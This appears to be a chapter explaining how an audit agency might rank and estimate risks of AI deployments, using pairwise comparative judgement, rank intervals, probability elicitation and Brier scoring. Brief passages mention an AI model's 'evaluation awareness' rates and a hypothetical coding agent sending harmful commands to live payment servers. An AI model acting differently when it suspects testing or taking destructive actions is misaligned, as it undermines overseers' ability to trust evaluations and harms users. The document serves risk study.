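Kinnear and colleagues quote earlier advice to use at least ten judges. Ten judges sharing 800 judgments would make 80 each. The software in Kimbell's project balanced how often each portfolio appeared and how often each judge saw the same portfolio, and it never showed a judge the same pair twice. The agency should do the same, and should give each assessor a mix of sectors so that the one who knows banking does not judge every bank.

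### The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models

A model fitted to all the verdicts together gives each deployment a *risk score*, which is its position on a shared scale. The score corrects for which other deployments it was compared with. Counting how often each deployment was judged riskier would give only a rough order, because it would understate the risk of one that happened to be compared with the riskiest others.

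The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the first such model in 1927. In his model, each item *i* has a fixed position s_i on a scale, but a judge's impression of it varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve centered on s_i. The judge picks the item that makes the stronger impression. In the simplest version, impressions of different items vary independently with the same standard deviation σ. The probability that a judge picks *i* over *j* is then the area under the standard bell curve to the left of (s_i − s_j)/(σ√2).

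The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, has a simpler formula:

P(judge picks *i* over *j*) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if *i* is ahead by 1 and to 0.95 if *i* is ahead by 3. In *Scale Separation Reliability*, Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2018) explain that this formula follows from the simplest version of Thurstone's model when the logistic curve replaces the bell curve. The two curves have nearly the same shape, so the choice between them rarely matters.

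Suppose judges compare a coding agent, a hospital assistant and an airline assistant two at a time, picking the riskier one, with fifteen judgments on each pair. They pick the coding agent over each of the other two, and the hospital assistant over the airline assistant, by 11–4 each time. The coding agent then has 22 wins, the hospital assistant 15 and the airline assistant 8.

The best-fitting scores make every deployment's expected number of wins equal its actual number (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024, *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*). The arithmetic is easier if each score *s* is converted to a *strength*, *a* = exp(*s*). The probability that *i* beats *j* is then a_i/(a_i + a_j). The calculation starts with every strength at 1. A deployment's new strength is its number of wins divided by a sum over its opponents, in which each term is the number of comparisons with that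 opponent divided by the sum of the two strengths.

For the coding agent, the first step gives 22 ÷ (15/2 + 15/2) = 1.47. The other two systems come to 1.00 and 0.53. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so each row of the table is divided by the airline assistant's strength.

| Step | Coding agent | Hospital assistant | Airline assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one step | 2.75 | 1.88 | 1 |
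| After two steps | 3.50 | 2.04 | 1 |
| After three steps | 3.76 | 2.03 | 1 |
| Final strength | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Risk score (natural logarithm) | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0 |

At these strengths, the coding agent should win 4/6 of its fifteen comparisons with the hospital assistant and 4/5 of its fifteen with the airline assistant. That makes 10 + 12 = 22 wins, which matches its actual total.

The method can't give a finite score to a deployment that wins or loses every comparison. In one of the datasets that Hamilton and Tawn examined, eight of 150 essays had this problem. The usual remedy is to move the win totals slightly away from the extremes, for example by counting 20 wins out of 20 as 19.7. When the pairs are random, Hamilton and Tawn prefer the statistician David Firth's 1993 method, which doesn't depend on an arbitrary constant.

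### What the scores leave out

Adding 5 to all three scores makes them 6.39, 5.69 and 5.00, but their differences and every predicted verdict stay the same. Scores shifted by any constant therefore fit the comparisons equally well, so the agency cannot find the shared risk level by adding judges or comparisons. It needs outside information, such as anchors, which are reference systems with known fault rates.

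The method is attractive mainly because of the same cancellation. Kimbell quotes Alastair Pollitt, who developed comparative judgement for school assessment, as explaining that a strict judge thinks less of both pieces of work and a lenient judge thinks more of both, but they can still agree on which is better. The comparison removes the effect of the judge's personal standard, but it also removes any information about the general standard of the work.

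The model's probability of 0.80 for the coding agent against the airline assistant means that a judge would call the coding agent riskier in about four comparisons out of five. It doesn't mean that the coding agent has an 80% chance of a fault, or that it is four times as likely as the airline assistant to have one. If one deployment were only slightly riskier but the files made this obvious, every judge would call it riskier and the gap in scores would be very large.

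The spread of the scores depends on the judges as well as the items. Kimbell reports a rule of thumb from Rangel-Smith and Lynch, who worked on the software, that scores from inexperienced judges have a standard deviation of about 1.9 to 2.5, and scores from experts about 6.6. If an agency took strengths of 4 and 1 to mean that one system was four times as likely to have a fault as the other, and then multiplied by harm, it would get different results from inexperienced and expert panels.

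### Signs that something has gone wrong

Suppose the same three deployments had produced different verdicts. The coding agent beats the hospital assistant 15–0, the hospital assistant beats the airline assistant 15–0, and the airline assistant beats the coding agent 8–7. The majority verdicts now form a cycle, so no order can agree with all of them. But the win totals are still 22, 15 and 8. When every pair is compared the same number of times, Bradley–Terry scores depend only on total wins, so the model returns the same scores as before.

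The agency can discover the cycle only by comparing predictions with verdicts pair by pair. The model predicts that the coding agent will win twelve of its fifteen comparisons with the airline assistant, but the agent won seven, too large a shortfall to attribute to chance. Perhaps the judges thought about damage when they compared the bank with the hospital, and about the number of users when they compared the bank with the airline. Asking them a better question might fix this. Cycles among deployments with close scores are less worrying, because a change in a few verdicts can produce them.

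With 400 judgments spread over 780 pairs, most pairs have one verdict or none, so the agency has to pool surprising verdicts by deployment and by judge. The software in Kimbell's project did this with "misfit" statistics, which identified portfolios that judges disagreed about and judges who often disagreed with the rest. When judges disagree about a deployment, its file may be ambiguous, or only some of them may have noticed a danger.

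Some judges should clearly be excluded. In one set of essay comparisons that Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed, the original researchers had dropped a judge who agreed poorly with the others and took an average of one second per verdict. Disagreement alone is a weaker reason to exclude a judge, because the dissenter on an audit panel may be the only one who understands how the coding agent's access to live servers works. The agency should ask for her reasons before it removes her verdicts.

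A milder form of the problem with separate groups can also arise if the financial deployments win every comparison with the medical ones. The comparisons then link the two groups but set no upper limit on the gap between them. More comparisons between the lowest-ranked financial deployments and the highest-ranked medical ones would settle the size of the gap.

### Why clever pairing makes an order look too reliable

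Comparing the most dangerous deployment with the safest one adds little information, because the answer is obvious. The statistical information in a comparison is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the first item wins. This is 0.25 for an even match, 0.22 when the odds are two to one and less than 0.05 when *p* is 0.95. *Adaptive* pairing therefore uses the verdicts so far to match items with similar scores. It should give the same precision with fewer judgments, but it distorts the statistic that most people use to check the result.

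That statistic, the *scale separation reliability*, equals (V − E)/V, where V is the variance of the fitted scores and E is the average of their squared standard errors. In Kimbell's project the scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical standard error of 0.67, which gives (9 − 0.45)/9 = 0.95. If the standard deviation had been 1.5, the same errors would have given 0.80. Anything that spreads the scores out therefore raises the reported reliability.

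Adaptive pairing exaggerates the spread of scores. Hamilton and Tawn explain that when two strong items are compared, one has to win, and the winner gets a very high score for beating a strong item. Enough further comparisons would even this out, but adaptive sessions usually stop early. In simulations reported in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) found that adaptive pairing produced reliabilities above 0.8 even when the verdicts were random.

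Critics replied that the simulations were unrealistic, so Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, tested adaptive pairing with examiners and real English essays. The reliability coefficient from the adaptive session was 0.97. To check whether this was inflated, they had the judges compare every pair in a subset of twenty essays, and the estimate fell to 0.82. Reliability in a separate session with random pairs was 0.70. The final version of the study gives these last two figures as 0.84 and 0.72. Despite its lower reliability, the order from random pairs agreed slightly better with the chief examiner's marks.

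Hamilton and Tawn's reanalysis of the same essays shows the stretching directly. The scores had a standard deviation of 4.65 with adaptive pairs, 1.77 with random pairs, and 1.52 with all the data combined. Kinnear and colleagues found a similar pattern across many studies. Among sessions with fewer than 52 comparisons per item, average reliability was 0.92 for the adaptive sessions and 0.85 for the others.

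Defenders of adaptive pairing now accept that it can overstate reliability. Kimbell describes a session with a reported reliability of 0.95 in which the orders from two separate teams of judges had a correlation of only 0.64. In two studies of mathematics work, by contrast, reliabilities were around 0.9 and the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87. The developers' remedy, from Rangel-Smith and Lynch, is to keep paired items at least 1.5 to 2.5 points apart and to ignore the reliability figure until each item has had twelve to fifteen comparisons. Kimbell reports that Bramley found this sensible but still asked whether adaptive pairing was worthwhile, since random pairs give a secure result with somewhat more work.

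RM Compare's *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* tells customers that the revised software is trustworthy, citing a 2025 study of spoken language in which high reliability went with strong agreement between halves of the panel. RM Compare sells the software, but agreement between halves is the right kind of evidence. Hamilton and Tawn propose another correction. They simulate the whole session many times from the fitted scores, including the adaptive choice of pairs, measure how much the simulated scores stretch, and subtract the difference. This removed almost all the bias in their tests, but it works only if the analyst knows exactly how the software chose the pairs.

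With forty deployments, the agency can answer Bramley's question fairly easily. It has few enough to pair them at random in the first round, and should calculate reliability from that round alone. It should also split the judges at random into two groups, fit each group's verdicts separately and correlate the two sets of scores. This tends to understate reliability, because each group has only half the data, but adaptive pairing is much less likely to inflate the correlation between two independent groups. Neither check can detect a mistake that all the judges share.

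### Above the cut-off, below it or in doubt

To judge whether the deployment in eighth place belongs there, the agency needs a range of possible ranks for each deployment, because a reliability of 0.8 describes only the order as a whole. *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons* (2023) derives these rank ranges from ranges for the differences between scores. Xia and Gu (2026), in *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons*, give a method for the Bradley–Terry model. They mainly aim to protect the privacy of the people who make the comparisons, but their reasoning about ranks is the same without that protection.

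For each pair, the agency calculates a range that should contain the true difference in scores. If the whole range is above zero, the first deployment surely ranks above the second. The agency then counts, for each deployment, how many others are surely above it and how many surely below. With five surely above and thirty surely below, its rank must lie between 6 and 10. With eight audits to give, this leads to a simple rule:

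| Comparisons with the other 39 | Possible ranks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least 32 surely below it | 8 or better | Surely above the cut-off |
| At least 8 surely above it | 9 or worse | Surely below the cut-off |
| Neither | Both sides of the cut-off | In doubt |

The ranges have to hold for all pairs at once. If each of 780 ranges had a 5% chance of being wrong, about 39 would be wrong. Xia and Gu therefore simulate new verdicts from the fitted scores many times, record the largest error across all pairs in each simulation, and make every range wide enough to cover the largest error in 95% of the simulations.

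This standard is hard to meet, and many deployments will still be in doubt after a first round of 400 judgments. A score's standard error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information in its comparisons. Twenty comparisons that carry 0.2 each give a standard error of 1/√4 = 0.5, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 0.7. A range for a single pair would extend about 1.4 either way, but ranges that must all hold at once would extend about twice as far. Two deployments would then have to differ by about 2.8 before the agency could be sure of their order, and judges agree 94% of the time at that gap. With 41 comparisons per deployment, the gap would still have to be about 1.9.

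The next judgments should go to the deployments that might fall on either side of the audit cut-off. Suppose the first round places one of forty deployments clearly above the cut-off and nineteen clearly below, leaving twenty in doubt and seven audits to assign. Judging each of the 190 pairs among those twenty once would give each doubtful deployment nineteen more comparisons and bring the total to 590 judgments. Spreading the same 190 judgments over all forty would add only nine or ten comparisons per deployment, and many would be between pairs whose order can't affect the audit list.

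The second round is mildly adaptive because its pairs depend on the results of the first. Comparing every doubtful pair limits the distortion this can cause, because no single verdict determines which systems are compared next. The agency can also fit the second round's results separately and check whether they give a similar order.

Judging can stop before the order is complete, since the agency only needs to know which deployments belong above the cut-off. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Risk Certificates for Pairwise-Judged Reranking*, apply this idea to web search, where a system must decide whether to replace one list of results with another. Their rule stops collecting comparisons once the new list could not be much worse than the old one under any pattern of relevance that fits the verdicts. It used 2.3 fewer comparisons per query, out of about 25, than a cruder stopping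 rule. The saving is modest, and the guarantee fails if the verdicts are wrong.

An agency that can tolerate an occasional mistake could use a looser standard. *Lagrangian Inference for Ranking Problems* (Liu, Fang and Lu, 2021) limits the expected share of wrong entries among the items its test places in the top group, instead of trying to avoid any error. This should leave fewer deployments in doubt.

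By either standard, "surely" accounts only for chance variation in the judges' verdicts. If the hospital assistant's safeguards have a weakness that none of the files mentions, every judge may rank the assistant low, and the calculation will put it surely below the cut-off. For deployments still in doubt when the judging budget runs out, the fitted scores remain the best guide for choosing the last few audits, but the agency should record that it chose those deployments on a narrow and uncertain margin.

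## Eliciting probabilities and checking them

An agency that has only compared its deployments can put the bank's coding agent first on its list, but it can't tell the minister how likely the agent is to cause serious trouble. That requires *probability elicitation*, a structured procedure for getting assessors to state how likely a defined event is. The assessors agree on the event, find out how often similar events have happened and break the event into steps. They each estimate the probabilities of the steps alone, discuss their answers and estimate again. The agency combines the final estimates and scores them at the end of the year.

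### Defining the event

A usable event has a time limit and a rule for deciding whether it happened. For the coding agent, the agency might choose the event that a change the agent makes or writes stops customers' card payments for at least an hour during 2027. The bank's outage log is used to decide whether it happened. If the log is unclear, three people named in advance decide by the end of March 2028.

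Precise wording helps settle whether an event that almost fits a question counts. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future of AI, asked a panel when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, this didn't count because both models were already out. If the question had been whether a government would "crack down on AI", forecasters on both sides could have claimed to be right.

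Borrowing a definition of "incident" from a database is risky because databases define the term differently. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares two of the best known. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD's monitor counts events that led to harm as incidents and events that plausibly could have as "hazards". If an engineer stops the coding agent just before it deletes the payments database, that is an incident under the AI Incident Database's definition and a hazard under the OECD's.

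### Starting from a frequency

Before they think about this agent, the assessors should ask how often similar ones have failed. Suppose the agency knows of fifty coding agents with access to live payment systems. Together they have run for eighty years and caused three outages of an hour or more, a rate of 3/80, or just under 4% per agent per year.

An incident rate depends on the amount of exposure (the eighty years) as much as on the count (the three outages). The AI Incident Database held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025, but nobody can turn that into a rate without knowing how much people used the systems involved. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents by a measure of exposure, such as the miles that driverless cars covered in California. It also allows for reports that arrive days or months late, and uses Google search data to separate a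 real rise in risk from a rise in public attention. Many harms never reach a public database, so a rate calculated from one is probably too low.

### Breaking the event into steps

The assessors then list what has to go wrong and estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step during the year | Probability, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
| The agent sends at least one harmful command to a live payment server | 0.60 |
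| The permission controls let at least one of these through | 0.30 |
| The bank's monitoring fails to stop it in time | 0.40 |
| Card payments stop for at least an hour | 0.50 |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.036, or 3.6%. This is close to the frequency for similar agents, though assessors who know that frequency may have adjusted their estimates for each step to bring the result closer to it.

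Small errors in the steps multiply into a large one. If every estimate in the table is too high by a factor of 1.2, the product is too high by a factor of 1.2⁴, or about 2.1, and the true probability is 1.7%. If every estimate is too low by the same factor, the true probability is 7.5%. With ten steps, the same error in each would change the product by a factor of about six. Errors in different directions partly cancel out, but assessors who are generally too relaxed, or too anxious, will err in the same direction at every step.

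The words "given the steps before it" can also change the result a lot. For example, the monitoring might miss only 10% of all harmful commands but 40% of those that have got past the permission controls, because the same mislabelled server causes both to fail. An assessor who put 0.10 in the table instead of 0.40 would get 0.9% rather than 3.6%.

A chain also covers only one route to the event. Payments might also stop because the agent writes a faulty update that engineers approve and install. If this second route has a 4% chance of causing an outage and is independent of the first, the chance that at least one route causes an outage is 0.036 + 0.04 − 0.036 × 0.04, or about 7.5%. Assessors who forget a route will underestimate the risk, even if they estimate the others carefully.

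Asking an expert who knows the deployment well for a single number may work just as well as these steps. But the steps show colleagues exactly where they disagree, which a single number can't. The agency could ask for both estimates and look into any deployment where they differ widely.

### Estimating alone, then together

SaferAI, a nonprofit that models risks from AI, uses the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol as a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's answers in between. For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and her confidence that the true value lies between the two limits.

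Having assessors estimate alone first keeps them from simply adopting the most senior person's number. Discussing the estimates afterwards brings out misread definitions and facts that only one assessor knew. Earlier research found that discussion makes human teams more accurate, according to *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025).

Suppose three assessors give final probabilities of 2%, 4% and 12% for the coding agent. The mean is 6% and the median is 4%. The median is safer if the 12% is a mistake, but the mean is better if that assessor has noticed a real problem. The agency should choose between the mean and the median before it sees the answers, or it may pick whichever result it prefers. Combining forecasts improves accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on a 2022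 contest between 169 experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual ones.

The agency should combine assessors' probabilities for the whole chain of events, not for each step. Suppose one assessor gives a 0.9 chance that the agent will send a harmful command and a 0.1 chance that the controls will fail to stop it, while another gives 0.1 and 0.9. Both put the chance of a harmful command getting through at 0.09. If the agency averages each step first, it gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is much higher than either assessor's estimate.

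### The Brier score

The usual way to score a probability is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

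*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, notes that the Brier score is "strictly proper", which means that assessors get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Lower scores are better. An assessor who believes there is a 10% chance of a fault can expect a score of 0.09 if she says 10%. If she says 20% to be cautious, or 0% to please the company, she can expect 0.10.

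Another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed in 1973 how to split the score:

Brier score = calibration term − discrimination term + base-rate term

To calculate the terms, the agency groups deployments that got the same probability. The calibration term is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of the group that proved faulty, averaged over all deployments. The discrimination term (forecasters usually call it "resolution") is the squared gap between that share and the share of all deployments that proved faulty, averaged in the same way. The base-rate term is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the overall share, and is the same for every assessor.

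In the earlier example of a year with four faulty deployments, one assessor gave all forty deployments 10%, and another gave 90% or 80%. A third assessor gave ten deployments 30%, and three of them proved faulty. The same assessor gave the other thirty 5%, and one of them proved faulty.

| Forecasts | Calibration term (lower is better) | Discrimination term (higher is better) | Base-rate term | Brier score |
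|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 90% and 80% | 0.577 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.577 |
| 30% and 5% | 0.0002 | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.077 |

For the assessor who used 30% and 5%, the discrimination term is (10 × (0.30 − 0.10)² + 30 × (0.033 − 0.10)²) ÷ 40 = 0.013. Her Brier score is the best of the three. But an agency that audited eight of the ten deployments she put at 30% would find only 2.4 faults on average, while it would find all four by using the assessor with by far the worst score. When the number of audits is fixed, the assessor with the best overall score may not be the best one to use.

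Bad calibration is also easier to correct than bad discrimination. If the assessor with the inflated numbers uses them consistently for several years, the agency can learn to read his 90% as "almost certainly faulty" and his 80% as "almost certainly sound". No such correction can separate faulty systems from sound ones when an assessor gives all forty the same number.

### Why a ranking has no calibration

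The split makes it clear why a ranking is neither well nor badly calibrated: without stated probabilities, nobody can calculate the calibration term.

Discrimination depends only on the order of the ranking. The standard measure is the area under the *ROC* ("receiver operating characteristic") *curve*. To draw the curve, the agency goes down its ranking one deployment at a time, moving the line up for each faulty deployment and to the right for each sound one. Both axes run from 0 to 1. If all the faulty deployments come first, the line goes straight up and then across, and the area under it is 1. A random order gives an area of about 0.5. The area equals the share of pairs of one faulty and one sound deployment in which the faulty one is ranked higher, with ties counting as half.

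With four faulty deployments and thirty-six sound ones, there are 144 such pairs. The area is 0.5 for the assessor who said 10% throughout and 1 for the one who said 90% and 80%. For the assessor who said 30% and 5%, 87 pairs are in the right order and 50 are tied, so the area is (87 + 25)/144, or 0.78.

If the assessor who said 90% and 80% had said 9% and 0.8% instead, he would have expected fewer than one faulty deployment instead of thirty-two, but the area under the ROC curve would still be 1 because the order would be the same. A ranking doesn't include a predicted number of faults, so there is no number to check against the outcome. If none of the forty deployments is faulty, or all of them are, there are no pairs of one faulty and one sound deployment to compare, and the area is undefined.

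### A quiet year among forty deployments

Checking probabilities against events is possible in principle but takes a very long time when faults are rare. Suppose one assessor gives each of the forty deployments a 1% chance of a serious fault in a year and another gives each 0.1%. If faults are independent, the chance of a year without a serious fault is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, under the higher forecast and 0.999⁴⁰, or 96%, under the lower one. A year without one therefore favours the lower forecast by only about 1.4 to 1, although the forecasts differ tenfold.

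Nine years in a row without a fault would favour the lower forecast by only twenty to one. A single year with exactly one fault is more informative, since it favours the higher forecast by about seven to one. If many of the forty deployments run on the same model, faults will cluster, years without a fault will be more common, and each will be even weaker evidence for the lower forecast.

The Brier score makes this worse when the agency averages it over common and rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of fifty questions about events with a base rate of 50% and fifty about events with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who states the base rate every time scores about 0.149. Predicting the rare events perfectly and stating the base rate for the common ones improves this only to 0.125, while doing the reverse improves it to 0.024. An agency that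 chose its assessors by average Brier score would mostly select for skill at predicting the common events, which it cares less about.

*Pitfalls* recommends also reporting the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. When a fault occurs, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get almost the same Brier score, 0.980 and 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9, so this score clearly penalizes the 0.1% forecast more.

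The agency can learn faster from more frequent events. It could ask for forecasts of near misses, or of how many harmful commands the coding agent will send in a month, and score these while it waits for serious faults. A run of clean audits can also put an upper limit on the risk. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses questions that researchers can settle quickly. An AI model predicts how much more or less often another model will pick misaligned answers after extra training on a certain dataset. Researchers then measure the rate by asking the trained model 200 multiple-choice questions, twenty times each.

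Small tests can even help predict failures too rare to show up in them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each query in a set was to produce a bad response, such as help with making dangerous chemicals. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, and used this to forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. This could help with the first step in the coding agent's chain, but it wouldn't help with the bank's permission controls.

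### How researchers put numbers on AI risk

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes two current proposals for quantifying AI risk. One uses a network of linked probabilities to set risk thresholds. The other comes from SaferAI, which has produced nine models of cyberattacks by people using AI, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe these models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

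Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes per year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage in dollars if it does. The probability of success is a chain like the coding agent's. The team first estimated every factor assuming AI gives attackers no real help. It then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks.

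The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked on only one of the nine models, the one for ransomware attacks on small companies, because that model alone required each of them to make about fifty estimates, twice. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates, playing five different experts. A computer then drew thousands of random values from the ranges, using a single expert's ranges for each draw, to produce a range for the total damage.

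On the ransomware model, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the dollar amounts were up to 70% lower. If all three were 70% lower, their product would be 97% lower. The human experts' estimate of how much AI increases total risk was sometimes more than ten times the AI's, even though their probabilities were close. The other eight of the nine models rely only on the AI's estimates.

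In two of those eight, the best AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. This seems to be partly an artefact, because the AI often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original ones, which cut off the rare, very costly attacks and lowered the average. Murray and colleagues, who built the most detailed numerical models of AI risk, trust the order of their estimates more than the numbers. They advise against basing decisions directly on their figures without further validation, but think the figures may already be useful for setting priorities.

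*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by a team at MIT and the University of Queensland, took a much broader approach. The team surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to things like democracy.

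| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

These figures assume that governments and companies take no new measures. With practical, affordable ones, the experts' probability for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%.

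The intervals show how precisely the survey measured the panel's average, but individual experts' estimates were much further apart. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophes. They say the results summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies, and they warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for much worse catastrophes (800 million deaths in one case). The scale also has a gap, since a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

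The same panel gave a rather different order when its members were asked to name their top three concerns. Unsafe reliance on AI came eighth on that list and twentieth by severity. All the experts answered this question, including those with no expertise in a given risk, so the two lists differ in who judged each risk as well as in what they were asked.

### Forecasts about AI that have come due

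The MIT panel's forecasts run to 2030, so nobody can score them yet, but some older forecasts about AI can now be checked. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of only 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests of ability, and experts gave 24.6%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar outcome in an earlier experiment, where AI's results on some tests fell at the far upper end of what forecasters had thought possible.

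Across all 38 questions settled so far in the tournament, on subjects from AI to hydrogen prices, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that always predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen. An audit agency will have the same problem, because in most years someone who predicts no serious faults will look like an excellent forecaster.

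Forecasts of how often a model will misbehave come closer to what the agency needs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the model's behaviour after release. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies. "Evaluation awareness" means the model shows signs of thinking it is being tested.

| Behaviour | Forecast from simulation | Previous model's rate | Observed rate |
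|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Evaluation awareness | 2.7 | 10.3 | 2.2 |

The simulation ranked these five behaviours almost correctly, with only mental health and self-harm swapped, but its rate for emotional reliance was a third of the real one. For four of the five, the previous model's rate was a better forecast. The simulation was useful for evaluation awareness, where behaviour had changed sharply from one model to the next. These corrected forecasts replaced the ones the researchers had registered in advance, so they are weaker evidence than uncorrected forecasts would be.

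AI models' own forecasts also rank outcomes well but misjudge their size. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five models predict how 269 changes to machine-learning programs would affect the programs' scores. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions shared about half their variation with the results. But all five models underestimated large changes. When a score moved by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted a move of 1.2. Bansal and colleagues point out that someone choosing which experiment to run mainly needs to know which ideas are better than others. They estimate that the idea Opus 5.5 ranked first would yield about 70% of the gain from the best idea.

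Several AI systems now forecast about as accurately as superforecasters on general questions about world events, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024. It is weak evidence of how well AI systems would forecast serious faults in particular deployments, for which there are far fewer past cases to learn from.

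### False precision

A critic could say that "3.6%" is worse than no number because it looks like a measurement. Modest errors in the four steps could make it 1.7% or 7.5%, but the minister will remember only the 3.6%. Assessors, human or AI, may also default to a few familiar numbers. Small changes in wording matter too. Saeri and colleagues warn that slightly different definitions of harm could move some of their risks across the 10% threshold that their main finding depends on.

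Defenders of numbers reply that the agency can publish the uncertainty along with the estimate. It can give the minister the median of 4%, the range of 2% to 12% across the three assessors, and the step they disagreed about. A ranking looks more cautious but leaves all of this out. The coding agent comes first whether the assessors all gave it 40% or were split between 1% and 30%. Ranges of possible ranks show when the order is in doubt, but not how uncertain the overall level of risk is.

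Numerical forecasts are also easier to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues contrast a forecast that damage will rise tenfold, which anyone can check against later figures, with one that it will rise "significantly". But checking forecasts of rare faults in forty deployments could take a decade.

The reply also assumes that people give wider ranges when their best guesses are more likely to be wrong. In SaferAI's study, experts should therefore have given wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's. The correlation between distance and width was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with an average of 0.38. Some experts apparently had little idea when they were likely to be wrong.

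Whether this matters depends on the decision. In the units used earlier, a fault in the airline's assistant does 1 unit of harm and a fault in the bank's coding agent does 20. Suppose an audit costs the equivalent of 0.05 units and prevents all the harm. Auditing the coding agent is then worthwhile if its probability of a fault is above 0.25%, which holds whether the true figure is 1.7% or 7.5%. For the airline's assistant the threshold is 5%. If the assessors' range for it runs from 2% to 12%, the agency doesn't know whether that audit is worth paying for, and it should tell the minister so.

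## How accurate people are when they compare and when they score

The three assessors who put the coding agent's risk at 2%, 4% and 12% may have noticed different things about it, or they may just differ in how readily they give high numbers. This tendency, called *severity*, affects any number an assessor gives to a single deployment, whether a probability or 6 out of 10 for risk. Researchers call such a number a *score*, which is different from the risk score that a model fits to comparisons. Pollitt pointed out that an assessor's severity cancels out when she compares two deployments.

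Suppose the true risks of two deployments are 0.5 apart on some scale. Assessors' severity varies with a standard deviation of 1, and other errors, such as overlooking a paragraph, have a standard deviation of 0.5 for each deployment. All the errors follow bell curves. If a different assessor scores each deployment, the difference between the scores has a variance of 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5, or a standard deviation of 1.58, and the riskier deployment gets the higher score 62% of the time. If one assessor sees both, her severity cancels out. The standard deviation falls to 0.71, and she puts the two in the right order 76% of the time.

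To reach 76% with separate assessors, the agency would have to average five people's scores for each deployment. That takes ten scores for each pair instead of one comparison.

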